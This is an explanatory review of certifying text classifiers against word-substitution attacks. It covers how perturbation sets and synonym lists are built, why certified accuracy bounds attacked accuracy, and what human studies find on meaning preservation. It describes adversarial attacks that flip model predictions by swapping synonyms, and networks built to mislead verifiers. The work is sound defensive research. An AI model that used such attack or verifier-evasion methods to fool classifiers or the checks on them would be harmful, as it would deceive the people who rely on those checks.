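# Certifying language models against word substitutions: how benchmarks are built and why certified and attacked accuracy differ

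## What a robustness certificate for a text classifier says

A text classifier assigns a piece of text to one of a fixed list of classes, such as "positive" or "negative" for a film review. Most are neural networks trained on labelled examples, and developers usually judge them by the share of new examples they classify correctly. That share doesn't measure whether a classifier still gets an example right when someone rewords it without changing its meaning. A robustness certificate is a mathematical proof that, for one particular text, no rewording from a specified collection makes the classifier give a wrong answer. In the work on word substitutions, the collection contains the texts made by replacing words with near-synonyms.

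Such a proof is useful because replacing a few words with similar ones can change a classifier's prediction. *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples* (Alzantot, Sharma and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a film review that complains of "terrible acting, terrible plot, and terrible choice of actors". A classifier with 90% accuracy on test reviews called it negative with 78% confidence. After the researchers changed the three uses of "terrible" to "horrific", "horrific" and "horrifying", "considered" to "regarded", and "kids" to "youngsters", the classifier called it positive with 59.8% confidence. In *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2019), a classifier switched from negative to positive when just one word, "found", was changed to "discovered" in "I've finally found a movie worse than". *S-GBT* (Bouri, Erradi and Saoud,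 2026) still describes language models as vulnerable to this kind of change.

An attack is a procedure that searches for such variants, and when it finds none, one may still exist. Huang, Stanforth and colleagues (2019), in *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation*, attacked a classifier on a sentence about a romp "that hollywood too rarely provides" and found no variant that changed its answer. They then tried every permitted variant and found that replacing "provides" with "gives" did change it.

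Two datasets recur in this work. IMDB consists of film reviews in two classes; Stanford's *Large Movie Review Dataset* page lists 25,000 "highly polar" reviews for training and 25,000 for testing. According to Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, it was the most common dataset in earlier verification work on language, although its relevance to safety-critical uses is unclear. SNLI, introduced by Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015) in *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*, contains 570,152 sentence pairs. The classifier must decide whether the second sentence (the hypothesis) follows from the first (the premise), contradicts it, or does neither. For example, "Some men are playing a sport" follows from "A soccer game with multiple males playing."

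Alzantot and colleagues counted an average of 229 words in IMDB reviews and about 9 in SNLI hypotheses. On SNLI, they let their attack change only the hypothesis. In one pair, they replaced "runner" with "racer", and the model's answer changed from entailment to contradiction.

### The perturbation set

A certificate needs an exact statement of the variants it covers. Jia and colleagues write a text as a sequence of words x = x₁, x₂, …, x_L and give each position i a set S(x, i) of words that may stand there. The set always includes the original word. (Benchmarks usually draw the other members from the word's near neighbours in an embedding, which represents words as vectors.) The perturbation set B(x) contains every text that takes one word from each of these sets:

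B(x) = S(x, 1) × S(x, 2) × … × S(x, L)

The number of variants in the set is the number of words allowed at each position, multiplied together. Jia and colleagues illustrate this with the fragment "made one of the best films". They allow three words for "made" (itself, "accomplished" and "delivered"), five for "best" and four for "films", while "one", "of" and "the" stay fixed. That gives 3 × 1 × 1 × 1 × 5 × 4 = 60 variants, including "delivered one of the better movies" and "accomplished one of the nicest cinema". Nobody would write the second, but the set includes it because the word at each position is chosen independently.

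The number of variants grows very quickly with the length of the text. A review of 100 words with three options per word has 3¹⁰⁰ variants, or about 5 × 10⁴⁷, and a computer that tested a billion of them per second would need more than 10³¹ years. In real reviews, many words have no permitted replacement and others have several. The median IMDB review in the benchmark of Jia and colleagues has about 10³¹ variants, roughly as many as 65 words with three options each would produce, and the review with the most variants has 10²⁷¹.

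Some benchmarks also cap the number of words that may change at once. Ye, Gong and Liu (2020), in *SAFER*, include such a cap, R, in their definition, though they mostly set it to the full length of the text, which removes the restriction. A low cap makes an enormous difference. With R = 3, the same 100-word review has

1 + (100 × 2) + (4,950 × 4) + (161,700 × 8) = 1,313,601

variants, where the terms count the texts with zero, one, two and three changed words. A computer can test all of those. Huang and colleagues did this for single sentences from film reviews, where three substitutions produced at most 5,136 variants.

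When the limit on changed words varies, researchers report a certified radius for each text, which is the largest number of changed words for which the guarantee holds. *CluCERT* (2025), which certifies large language models, defines certified accuracy at level δ as the share of test inputs whose radius is at least δ. A percentage certified for two changed words therefore measures something different from a percentage certified for unlimited changes, even on the same reviews.

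### Four accuracies and their order

Let F be the classifier, and let each test example consist of a text x and its correct label y. Four measures describe the classifier's performance, each as a share of all test examples:

- Clean accuracy counts the examples with F(x) = y.
- Robust accuracy counts those with F(x′) = y for every variant x′ in B(x).
- Certified accuracy counts those for which a verifier, a procedure that searches for a proof, establishes that F(x′) = y for every x′ in B(x).
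- Attack accuracy counts those that the classifier gets right in their original form and for which the attack finds no variant with F(x′) ≠ y.

All four require answers to be correct as well as stable. A classifier that calls every review positive never changes its answer, but its robust accuracy is only 50% on a test set with equal numbers of positive and negative reviews.

Robust accuracy is the quantity of interest, and for sets of 10³¹ variants nobody can measure it directly. The neighbouring measures enclose it. Suppose the verifier has proved an example and the proof is valid. Then the classifier is right on every variant, so the example also counts towards robust accuracy. Now take any example that counts towards robust accuracy. No variant in the set causes an error, so an attack that stays inside the set has nothing to find, and the example counts towards attack accuracy as well.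 Since attack accuracy only counts examples with a correct original answer, it cannot exceed clean accuracy. Hence:

certified accuracy ≤ robust accuracy ≤ attack accuracy ≤ clean accuracy

Jia and colleagues report that their best IMDB model has 74.2% certified accuracy and 75.0% accuracy under attack on the same 1,000 reviews, so its robust accuracy on those reviews lies between the two figures. The difference, 0.8 percentage points, is the certified-empirical gap.

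Suppose a classifier correctly labels all ten reviews in a test set in their original form. The verifier proves that no allowed substitution changes the label for six of them, the attack finds substitutions that change the label for two others, and the last two remain undecided.

| Reviews | Verifier | Attack | Robust? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | proof | finds no error | yes |
| 2 | no proof | finds an error | no |
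| 2 | no proof | finds no error | unknown |

Clean accuracy is 100%, attack accuracy 80% and certified accuracy 60%, so the gap between attack and certified accuracy is 20 percentage points. Robust accuracy may be 60%, 70% or 80%. Without any change to the classifier, a stronger verifier could raise certified accuracy by proving one of the undecided reviews, and a stronger attack could lower attack accuracy by breaking one. Comparing the results review by review can also reveal errors that the totals hide. If the attack had broken one of the six proved reviews and only one other, the totals would still be 60% and 80%, but there must be an error in either the verifier or the attack.

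Certified accuracy is guaranteed not to exceed attacked accuracy only if both figures are for the same classifier, which is easy to miss in published results. Ye and colleagues attacked BERT, Google's pretrained language model, and its accuracy on IMDB reviews fell from 91% to 20.1%. They also report a certified accuracy of 87.35% with BERT. This figure can be higher because it is for a smoothed classifier, which takes a vote among BERT's answers on many randomly altered copies of a review. The 20.1% is an upper bound on ordinary BERT's accuracy under worst-case substitutions, while the 87.35% is a lower bound on the voting classifier's, so neither figure bounds the other.

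The perturbation set must match too. Ye and colleagues trained and certified a model on IMDB using Jia and colleagues' method but their own synonym table, and obtained a certified accuracy of 79.74%. This is higher than the 75.0% accuracy under attack in Jia and colleagues' paper, which permitted different words. A gap computed from these two figures would be negative and meaningless.

Attack papers often use only a subset of the test examples. Alzantot and colleagues report a 97% success rate on IMDB, but they attacked only reviews that the model already classified correctly. With a clean accuracy of 90%, the 3% on which the attack failed make up about 2.7% of all reviews.

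### Sound, complete, deterministic and probabilistic certificates

The lower bound also depends on the verifier being sound. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) describes a verifier as a procedure that can return "true", "false" or "unknown". It is sound if the classifier is robust whenever the verifier returns "true". If the verifier is unsound, certified accuracy can exceed the classifier's actual robust accuracy.

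A verifier is complete if, given enough time, it returns "true" for every text on which the classifier is robust. Soundness and completeness are independent. A procedure that always returns "unknown" is sound but not complete, since it never certifies any text. An attack that returns "true" whenever it finds no error is complete, as Szász and colleagues point out, but not sound. Testing every variant is both sound and complete, but is feasible only when the set of variants is small enough.

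For the large sets, complete verification takes a lot of computation. Li, Xie and Li (2020) note in *SoK* that complete verification of neural networks is NP-complete, which means that no known method is fast in every case. With a time limit, a complete verifier can therefore leave some cases undecided. Ladner and colleagues describe a run on image classifiers in which a complete verifier had 1,000 seconds per task and still timed out on 2,994 of 60,000 tasks. Incomplete verifiers are faster because they compute only a cautious estimate of the worst case. When one of them fails to certify a text, either the classifier is not robust on that text or the estimate was too loose, and we can't tell which from the failure alone.

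A deterministic certificate is always correct if the mathematics and the program are right. A probabilistic certificate allows a small, stated chance that the verifier approves a text on which the classifier is not robust. Ye and colleagues, whose method uses random samples, give the example of a 1% significance level. If 200 of 1,000 test reviews were not robust, a procedure at that level would wrongly certify at most two of them on average. With a probabilistic certificate, certified accuracy is a lower bound up to a small statistical error, which a benchmark should report with it.

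A verification method can be sound on paper while the program that implements it is not. In the 2026 verification competition, Ladner and colleagues awarded 10 points for a correct result and deducted 150 for an incorrect one. Eight of the thirteen tools still had incorrect results or missing counterexamples. Two tools, including the overall winner, had one each, and an early prototype had 955. Claims of robustness are harder to check than claims of failure, because anyone can run the classifier on the variant an attack found, but a bare "true" from a verifier comes with nothing comparable to run.

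Verifiers usually reason about a network that calculates with exact real numbers, but the deployed network rounds, so a proof about the exact network does not automatically hold for the running program. With rounding, the result can depend on the order of operations. In one standard format, with rounding downwards, 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ gives 0, but 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1 gives 1. Szász and colleagues built networks that exploit such differences to behave one way in the verifier's analysis and another way in use, and these networks misled every verifier the researchers tested. The networks were deliberately malicious, so the result does not imply that ordinary certificates often fail.

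### What a certificate does not promise

Even a flawless certificate covers only the texts in B(x). A set built from word replacements contains no text with an added or deleted word, and Jia and colleagues say they would still like to handle insertions and deletions. Typing errors and paraphrases that reorder a sentence also fall outside the set, unless the benchmark adds them. A classifier certified on a review may therefore still misclassify the same review with one "really" added.

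A certificate applies only to the review it was computed for. A certified accuracy of 74.2% means that the verifier succeeded on 74.2% of the reviews in a particular test sample, and it does not give each new review a 74.2% guarantee. A user can run the verifier on a new review, but without a known label it can prove only that the classifier's answer stays the same across the set of allowed substitutions, not that the answer is correct.

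The formal definition gives every variant the original text's label y, which is perhaps the least visible assumption. One of the IMDB variants in Jia and colleagues changes "Jim Carrey shines in this beautiful movie" to "Jim Carrey stars in this handsome movie" and, further on, "I thought it was incredible" to "I figured it was unthinkable". Much of the praise has gone, but the text is still labelled positive and a negative answer counts as an error. Alzantot and colleagues asked 20 volunteers to judge 100 altered reviews from their own attack, and 92.3% of the responses matched the original label. That is reassuring about those 100 texts, but a certificate covers every combination in the set, including the many that no person has read.

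## Defining which words may replace which

A certificate for word substitutions covers exactly the texts that the lists S(x, i) permit. A benchmark needs such lists for tens of thousands of words, so researchers usually generate them automatically. The most reused lists are those that Jia and colleagues adapted for certification from the attack of Alzantot and colleagues. *Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP* (2025) and Bouri and colleagues also define a word's substitutes as its nearest neighbours within some distance, and let every word change. *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) keeps the original limits of eight neighbours and a distance of 0.5.

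### From word vectors to a list of neighbours

The construction starts from GloVe, a published collection of word vectors computed from which words occur near each other in large amounts of text. Words that occur in similar contexts, including opposites, get similar vectors. *Counter-fitting Word Vectors to Linguistic Constraints* (Mrkšić, Ó Séaghdha and colleagues, 2016) lists the nearest GloVe neighbours of "expensive" as "pricey", "cheaper", "costly", "overpriced" and "inexpensive". An attacker allowed to make these substitutions could turn a complaint about prices into praise.

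Their remedy, counter-fitting, moves the finished vectors. It measures the distance between two words as one minus the cosine of the angle between their vectors, so the distance is 0 when the vectors point the same way and 1 when they are at right angles. It then searches for new vectors that make the sum of three penalties as small as possible:

- Each pair of known antonyms adds 1 minus their distance, until they are at least at right angles.
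- Each pair of known synonyms adds their distance.
- Each pair of words that started within 0.2 of each other adds any increase in their distance.

The penalty on increases in distance preserves much of the original vectors' information about words missing from the synonym and antonym lists. Mrkšić and colleagues took 31,828 synonym pairs from a paraphrase database, and 12,802 antonym pairs from the same database and from WordNet, a dictionary-like database compiled by hand. They tested the adjusted vectors on word pairs that people had rated for similarity. For GloVe, the rank correlation with those ratings rose from 0.41 to 0.58, while the average human annotator reaches 0.78.

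After counter-fitting, the neighbours of "expensive" are "costly", "pricy", "overpriced", "pricey" and "afford". The opposites are gone, but "afford" is neither a synonym nor an adjective. The neighbours of "British" now include "London" and "BBC". A counter-fitted neighbour is therefore only a candidate synonym, and whether people accept it as a replacement must be tested separately.

Alzantot and colleagues built their attack on these vectors. It changes one word at a time, in four steps:

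1. Find the eight nearest neighbours of the word by Euclidean (straight-line) distance.
2. Discard any neighbour further away than 0.5.
3. Put each remaining candidate into the sentence, score it with a language model, which estimates how probable a sequence of words is, and keep the four with the highest scores.
4. Insert the candidate that most increases the classifier's confidence in the wrong answer.

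Steps 1 to 3 determine which replacements are permitted, and step 4 is part of the search. Without the distance threshold, even a word with no synonyms would get eight replacements, because every word has eight nearest neighbours, however distant. The attack never replaces common articles and prepositions, and it may change at most 20% of the words in a film review or 25% of those in an SNLI hypothesis.

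Jia and colleagues describe the language-model filter as a limit on how far a replacement may reduce the probability of the text. Such a limit can reject every candidate or none. The filter in the original paper instead ranks the candidates and keeps the top four, even when all of them read badly, and it drops the fifth even when all five read well.

### Fixing the set before any edit

The original attack computes both the neighbours and the language-model scores from the text as already edited. Suppose "fine" is a neighbour of "good", and "delicate" is a neighbour of "fine" but not of "good". Two successive edits can then turn "good" into "delicate". Changing one word can also alter how the language model ranks candidates for the word beside it, so an edit can make some replacements available and rule out others. Jia and colleagues call the result a "hard-to-define attack surface".

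This is manageable for an attack, which follows only some of the possible sequences of edits. A proof has to cover the text at the end of every sequence, and finding all those texts would mean tracing every sequence, the enumeration that certification is meant to avoid.

Jia and colleagues therefore compute every list from the original text and forbid replacing the same word twice. They also turn the filter into a limit. A neighbour x̃ᵢ may replace the word xᵢ if

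log P(xᵢ₋₆ … x̃ᵢ … xᵢ₊₆) ≥ log P(xᵢ₋₆ … xᵢ … xᵢ₊₆) − 5

where P is the probability that a language model assigns to the word with six neighbouring words on each side. The slower language model of the earlier attack saw only one word on each side. With natural logarithms, the limit of 5 lets a replacement make the passage up to about 148 times less probable, so it removes only the clearly unsuitable candidates.

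Once the lists are fixed, anyone can check an attack's output with one lookup per word. A verifier can also treat each position separately. For position i, it takes the smallest and largest value of every vector coordinate among the words in S(x, i). The resulting box contains the vector of every permitted word at that position, whichever words are chosen at other positions. However, the filter scores each replacement with all the other words unchanged, so the lists can permit two replacements that are acceptable separately but not together.

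Jia and colleagues apply the filter only at test time. They train the model to withstand all the neighbours, including those the filter would remove, so that it does not become specialised to one language model. This is safe because a certificate for a set also covers every subset. Conversely, an error that an attack finds in a subset is also an error in the full set.

The counter-fitted vocabulary in this benchmark has 50,000 words, and no word outside it may be replaced. Jia and colleagues point out that a classifier could therefore reach a high certified accuracy on IMDB by relying on words outside the vocabulary. They don't consider this real robustness, so they delete those words from each review before classifying it. A classifier could presumably still rely on the many words inside the vocabulary that have no neighbours.

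Later reuse can change the set without changing its name. *TextAttack* (2020) introduced an attack library that contains versions of both attacks. The library's published code for the Jia version keeps the eight neighbours, the distance of 0.5, and the filter with six words on each side and a limit of 5. But it also excludes stop words (very common words such as "the") and caps changes at 20% of the words, which Jia and colleagues' definition does not. If the neighbour lists and language models otherwise agree, this attack searches only part of the certified set. Accuracy under the attack is still a valid upper bound, but probably a looser one, which makes the gap between certified and attacked accuracy look larger than it would with a search of the full set.

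### Why synonyms cannot simply be merged

An apparently simple way to make a classifier robust to synonyms is to put all words that can replace each other into one class and give the whole class a single vector. The classifier could not then distinguish a text from its variants, so it would give the same answer for the whole perturbation set, and its certified accuracy would equal its clean accuracy.

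This works only if similarity carries over from one pair of words to the next, and it doesn't. If "good" may become "decent" and "decent" may become "passable", all three must share a class, along with every neighbour of "passable", and so on. When Jia and colleagues followed these links through their 50,000 words, one class contained 19,122 of them, including "good", "bad", "excellent" and "terrible". A sentiment classifier that receives the same vector for "excellent" and "terrible" loses most of the information it needs. Another 24,389 words had no neighbours, which left only 6,489 in classes of moderate size.

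Results from Ye and colleagues suggest that partial merging has a similar drawback. Their smoothed classifier votes over copies of a text in which random words from a pool replace the originals. They build each pool by following chains of synonyms, but keep only the K closest words. A larger pool makes a text and its variants harder for the classifier to distinguish. With K = 20, clean accuracy on IMDB was 88.47% and certified accuracy was 65.58%. Raising K to 100 increased certified accuracy to 81.16% and barely changed clean accuracy, which was 88.09%. With K = 1,000, nearly every correct answer was certified, but clean accuracy fell to 67.54% and certified accuracy to 65.13%.

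These pools are separate from the synonym sets that the certificate covers. A reader who mistakes the 100-word pool for the synonym set will greatly overestimate the guarantee.

### Other sources of replacements

Ye and colleagues count as synonyms all words whose counter-fitted vectors have a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with the original word's, with no limit of eight. For vectors of length one, a cosine of 0.8 corresponds to a Euclidean distance of about 0.63, so the threshold is also looser than 0.5, though the comparison is rough because they process the vectors further. Their relation is symmetric, so if one word may replace another, the reverse is also allowed. Lists of eight nearest neighbours need not be symmetric, because a word in a crowded region may be among the eight nearest to an isolated word without the reverse being true. When each word's pool contains every word reachable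 through a chain of synonyms, symmetry ensures that synonyms have pools of equal size, which the voting certificate requires.

People chose the synonyms in WordNet, which avoids errors such as replacing "expensive" with "afford". But WordNet groups words by sense, and many words have several, so a benchmark that doesn't determine which sense a text uses will permit synonyms for the wrong one. *CluCERT* builds its pool of candidates mainly from WordNet and adds embedding neighbours and specialist vocabulary. A WordNet list is as convenient for a verifier as a neighbour list, because both are tables that exist before anyone edits the text.

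Another human-made source is the sememe, which *Word-level Textual Adversarial Attacking as Combinatorial Optimization* (2019) defines as the smallest unit of meaning. The database HowNet uses about 2,000 sememes to label each sense of more than 100,000 English and Chinese words. A benchmark can let two words replace each other when a sense of one has the same sememes as a sense of the other. Words with several senses link the resulting classes, so chains form again. If each word had only one sense, the classes would be separate and merging would work.

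Masked language models such as BERT can also propose replacements. They predict a hidden word from its surroundings, so their proposals usually suit the sentence better than entries from a fixed dictionary. But a replacement that fits the sentence can still change the correct label, since "good" and "terrible" both fit well in "a ___ film". A verifier can use the proposals if the benchmark collects them once, from the original text, because they then form ordinary lists S(x, i). If the attack generates new proposals after every edit, the set again depends on the order of edits.

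### Programs, budgets and distances

All the sets so far keep the number of words constant. *Robustness to Programmable String Transformations via Augmented Abstract Training* (Zhang, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni, 2020) describes sets that can change it, by defining each set as a small program. The program lists transformations, each with a rule for what it matches, a rule for what may replace the match, and a maximum number of uses. A transformation that deletes a stop word once turns "They are at school" into "They at school" or "They are school". With two uses, it also produces "They school". Different transformations can be combined as long as they alter separate parts of the text.

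When each type of edit can be used only a few times, it can be feasible to measure robustness exactly by testing every variant of a text. With up to four deleted stop words and two synonym substitutions, a 56-token text has at most 68,002 variants, and the researchers could test them all. For a sentiment classifier with up to two deletions and two substitutions, they measured a robust accuracy of 64.4%, compared with 68.9% under an attack. Exhaustive testing soon becomes impractical for character edits, because a 300-character text has more than 20 billion variants with up to four deleted characters and one character mistyped as a neighbouring key.

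When the set cannot be enumerated, Zhang and colleagues enclose it in a region of vector space. Let x be the original text as a list of numbers, and let x₁ and x₂ each contain one edit, at different places. The text with both edits is x + (x₁ − x) + (x₂ − x). It lies halfway between x + 2(x₁ − x) and x + 2(x₂ − x), so doubling the length of each single edit produces a region that includes the combination. The region also includes points twice as far from x as any permitted single edit. On one task that combined swapped and mistyped characters, a model trained entirely on such regions had a clean accuracy of 58.8%, compared with 77.0% for ordinary training.

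This method requires edits that keep the length of the text. A deletion moves every later word forward, so the box for position i no longer describes the word there. Zhang, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni (2021), in *Certified Robustness to Programmable Transformations in LSTMs*, solve this for LSTMs, which read a text word by word and carry an internal state forward. Their verifier stores bounds on that state for each combination of words read and edits used, and merges the bounds of variants that reach the same combination. For a fixed set of transformations and limits, the computation grows only in proportion to the length of the text. However, the method depends on how LSTMs and their close relatives read.

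A much simpler definition limits the number of changed words to d and lets each become anything. Zeng, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Certified Robustness to Text Adversarial Attacks by Randomized [MASK]*, certify such sets with a method called RanMASK, which hides random words and takes a vote over the resulting copies. If the hidden words include all the changed ones, the original and the variant produce identical copies, whatever the replacements were. RanMASK therefore needs no synonym list and also covers misspellings. The definition's weakness is that a single unrestricted change can reverse the meaning of a sentence.

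Other work defines the set by distance around the word vectors. *A Survey of Adversarial Defences and Robustness in NLP* (2022) describes POPQORN, a verifier that proves that the answer of a recurrent network (the family to which LSTMs belong) stays the same within such a ball. Balls suit verifiers well because one number gives their size and no list is needed. But most points in a ball correspond to no word, and a small ball may contain no word except the original. A radius of 0.1 also means different things in two models whose vectors have different scales. (Regions around the embedding of a whole sentence raise further problems of their own.)

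Xie and Alanwar use plain boxes of this kind as well as boxes built from the eight-neighbour lists. A factor between 0 and 1 sets how far the list-based boxes extend from the original word. At 1, they contain all the listed neighbours, but at 0.5 they extend only half as far, so a certificate may not cover any actual replacement.

Certificates described as covering synonym substitution can use different measures of distance. *Text-CRS* (Zhang, Hong and colleagues, 2023) compares several methods that rely on random copies. SAFER, by Ye and colleagues, counts changed words, CISS uses the Euclidean distance between vectors, and Text-CRS adds up the absolute differences between coordinates. The paper also criticises earlier work for treating all synonyms as equally likely. This criticism concerns how a method draws its random copies. A perturbation set has no probabilities, so a certificate must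 cover an unlikely synonym as fully as a likely one.

### One sentence under three definitions

The sentence "The actors made a dull film look like great fun" has ten words. Suppose that a synonym table offers these replacements and leaves the other four words fixed:

- actors: performers, players
- dull: boring, tedious, dreary
- film: movie, picture
- look: seem
- great: terrific, superb
- fun: enjoyment

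If every word can be replaced by any of its synonyms, the six words have 3, 4, 3, 2, 3 and 2 options, including the original, so the set contains 3 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 3 × 2 = 432 texts.

If at most two words may be replaced by synonyms, there are 61 possible texts. One is the original, 2 + 3 + 2 + 1 + 2 + 1 = 11 have one replacement, and 49 have two. The 49 comes from multiplying the numbers of synonyms for each pair of words and adding the products.

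If at most two words may change to anything in a vocabulary of 50,000, each of the ten positions has 49,999 alternatives, and there are 45 pairs of positions:

1 + (10 × 49,999) + (45 × 49,999²) = 112,496,000,036

Writing the sentence twice in a row shows how each count grows with length.

| What may change | Ten words | Twenty words |
|---|---|---|
| Every word, within its synonyms | 432 | 186,624 |
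| At most two words, within their synonyms | 61 | 242 |
| At most two words, to anything | 112,496,000,036 | 474,982,000,171 |

Doubling the length of a text squares the number of variants when every word may change, but only roughly quadruples it when at most two words may change. For long reviews, the unlimited synonym set is therefore by far the largest.

The 61 texts belong to both of the other sets, so a certificate for either set covers them. Neither of the two larger sets contains the other. "The performers made a boring movie seem like terrific enjoyment" changes six words, which exceeds any limit of two. "The actors made a dull film look like no fun" changes only one word, but it replaces "great" with "no", which is not a synonym. A classifier certified for two arbitrary changes must give this sentence the same label as the original, although a reader would probably reverse it. On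 short texts, a classifier can therefore get a better certified result by ignoring a word that matters.

The number of variants is also a poor guide to how hard the proof is. A computer can test each of 61 or 432 texts. For long texts, a verifier that works with boxes handles unlimited synonym changes easily, because each position is independent. If at most two words may change, the positions are no longer independent. A box verifier that ignores this limit remains sound but has to prove more than the benchmark requires. RanMASK doesn't use the replacements, so the size of the vocabulary makes no difference to it.

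### Whether the defender may know the list

Zeng and colleagues object to all certificates based on a synonym table. They argue that such certificates assume the defender knows in advance how the attacker will choose replacements, although attackers don't have to use the defender's table. They point to existing attacks that allow up to 50 synonyms per word, use BERT to generate new candidates, or misspell words, as in "fo0tba1l". Ye and colleagues leave replacements outside the table to future work. They suggest adding a token for unknown words to every synonym set, but call this naive.

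The objection holds for security. An attacker trying to get a message past a filter will use whatever works, and a proof that covers only eight neighbours per word gives no guarantee against other substitutions. Publishing the list doesn't help, since attackers can use it to see which words to avoid.

RanMASK still has a perturbation set, because its theorem covers only variants with at most d changed words. The defender must therefore assume how many words the attacker will change, instead of which words will replace them. An attacker can exceed that number, just as an attacker can use replacements that aren't in a particular thesaurus. Zeng and colleagues certify more than half of the texts in a news dataset against any five word changes, and more than half of the sentences in a film-review dataset against any two. The attack of Alzantot and colleagues changed 14.7% of the words in a film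 review on average, or about 15 words in a 100-word review.

Every method must state some limit on which words may replace which. If any word could replace any other, all texts of the same length would be variants of each other, and a classifier would be robust only if it gave them all the same answer. A defender who distrusts one synonym table can combine several, and a certificate for the combined tables covers each of them. But the larger set of substitutions is harder to certify, and the classifier may have to ignore more differences that matter.

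The objection is less damaging for a benchmark, because a benchmark tests whether the classifier treats the listed words as interchangeable in a given text. The result is useful even if no attacker ever sees the list, provided that the words really are interchangeable.

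## Checking that the replacements keep the meaning

A verifier cannot check whether the words on a list are interchangeable. When a replacement changes the correct label, the benchmark penalises the right answer and rewards a classifier that overlooks the change. *Balanced Adversarial Training* (Chen, Ji and Evans, 2022) calls a classifier fickle if its answer changes although the correct label has not, and obstinate if its answer stays the same although the correct label has changed. Robust accuracy is meant to penalise only fickleness, but a more obstinate classifier can score higher if the set contains replacements that change the correct label.

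### How wrong labels distort the score

Suppose a test set has 1,000 reviews, and for 100 of them the perturbation set contains at least one variant that readers would put in the other class. A classifier that agrees with readers on every text then has a robust accuracy of only 90%. It could reach 100% only by misclassifying at least one variant of each of those 100 reviews.

More generally, let q be the share of test examples with at least one such variant. The ideal classifier has robust accuracy 1 − q. A classifier with robust accuracy r must be obstinate on at least r + q − 1 of the examples, if that number is positive. Jia and colleagues report a certified accuracy of 74.2% on IMDB. If q were 30%, the verifier would have proved for at least 4.2% of the reviews that the classifier gives some variant the wrong answer. If q were 10%, that share could be anything from zero to 10%.

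Even if some replacements change a text's correct label, certified accuracy is still a lower bound on robustness to the variants that keep it, because a proof for the whole set also covers those variants. Attack accuracy may no longer be an upper bound, because some of the predictions counted as errors may be correct.

The clearest demonstration comes from images. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) took a classifier of handwritten digits with a certified accuracy of 87% for small changes to every pixel. They altered digits within the certified limits until people read them as different digits. The classifier agreed with people on 60% of the images altered by a program and 12% of those altered by hand. The proof was correct, but it covered some changes that turn one digit into another.

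Tramèr and colleagues also show why no general measure of similarity can prevent this. An ideal measure would place every input closer to all inputs with the same label than to any input with a different one. With such a measure and one labelled example per class, anyone could solve the task by giving each new input the label of the nearest example. Constructing the measure is therefore as hard as solving the task. A benchmark can still keep its sets small enough to contain few wrong labels, but it then leaves out many harmless rewordings.

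For text, Chen and colleagues used SAFER's method of random synonym replacement to train BERT on MNLI, a set of sentence pairs with the same three labels as SNLI. The training lowered the success rate of a synonym attack from 36% to 11%, but raised the success rate of an attack that inserts one antonym from 56% to 63%. In one pair, changing "employers" to "employee" left the classifier 99.5% confident that the hypothesis followed. Clean accuracy barely changed, so the usual measures would have shown only an improvement. The experiment shows a side effect of training for stability. It cannot be used to estimate how many listed synonyms fail to keep the meaning, because the antonyms did not come from the synonym lists and some antonym swaps leave the label unchanged.

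### What people make of the altered texts

People who design attacks have usually been optimistic that their substitutions preserve meaning. In *Is BERT Really Robust?*, Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019) presented an attack called TextFooler and claimed that it preserves meaning, grammar and the class that people assign to the text. In *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) tested whether TextFooler and an attack by Alzantot and colleagues preserve meaning. For each combination of attack and dataset, they drew 100 successful variants and asked ten paid judges per variant whether the changes preserved the original meaning, on a scale from 1 ("strongly disagree") to 5 ("strongly agree"). TextFooler averaged 3.28 and the other attack 2.70, both below the average of 4 that they required.

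This can be consistent with the study by Alzantot and colleagues, in which volunteers' answers matched the original label 92.3% of the time. Those volunteers judged the sentiment of the reviews, and a review can lose much of its meaning and remain negative. The wording of the question also matters, since Morris and colleagues warn that people tend to call two passages "similar" when they share most of their words, even if the meanings differ.

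Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021), in *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, had people judge single replacements. For each of four attacks, they collected 100 replacements with 11 words of context and asked five people about each, on a scale from 1 to 7. Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023), in *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, asked 378 participants for the sentiment of whole texts of up to 50 words from nine attacks. Participants gave the expected label to 88.8% of the unaltered texts and 71.9% of the altered ones. The two studies rank the attacks they share in the same order, although the levels are far apart:

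| Attack | Source of replacements | Replacements rated above "somewhat agree" that meaning is kept | Altered texts given the original label |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | counter-fitted neighbours | 24% | 85.9% |
| PWWS | WordNet | 13% | 74.8% |
| BERT-Attack | BERT's proposals | 7% | 71.1% |
| BAE | BERT's proposals | 3% | 55.4% |

Dyrmishi and colleagues also included the attack of Jia and colleagues, which draws on nearly the same lists as the certified benchmark. Participants gave its texts the original label 84.2% of the time, not significantly less often than they did for unaltered texts. This is the best available evidence that the benchmark's labels mostly hold for sentiment. Participants suspected that a computer had altered 46.5% of the attack's texts, but a certificate only needs its variants to have the right label, not to look natural.

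Hauser and colleagues went on to estimate how often an entire altered text is valid. If a share v of replacements is valid, and p(i) is the probability that an attack changes i words, then

P(valid text) ≈ Σᵢ p(i) · vⁱ

If each replacement has a 24% chance of keeping the meaning (v = 24%), a text with two changes is valid about 6% of the time, and one with three changes about 1%. They conclude that between 96% and 99% of successful attacks don't preserve meaning. The formula treats replacements as independent and requires every one to keep the meaning, so it can't be used to estimate how often a text keeps its label. Dyrmishi and colleagues found no correlation between the share of words changed, up to 40%, and the chance that people chose the original label.

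These studies could either overstate or understate how much the substitutions covered by a certificate change a text's meaning. People saw only variants that had fooled a classifier. Since a good classifier reacts to real changes of meaning, these variants probably preserve meaning less well than random members of the set. But the attack of Jia and colleagues changed at most 20% of the words in these tests, while their certificates also cover texts in which every replaceable word has changed.

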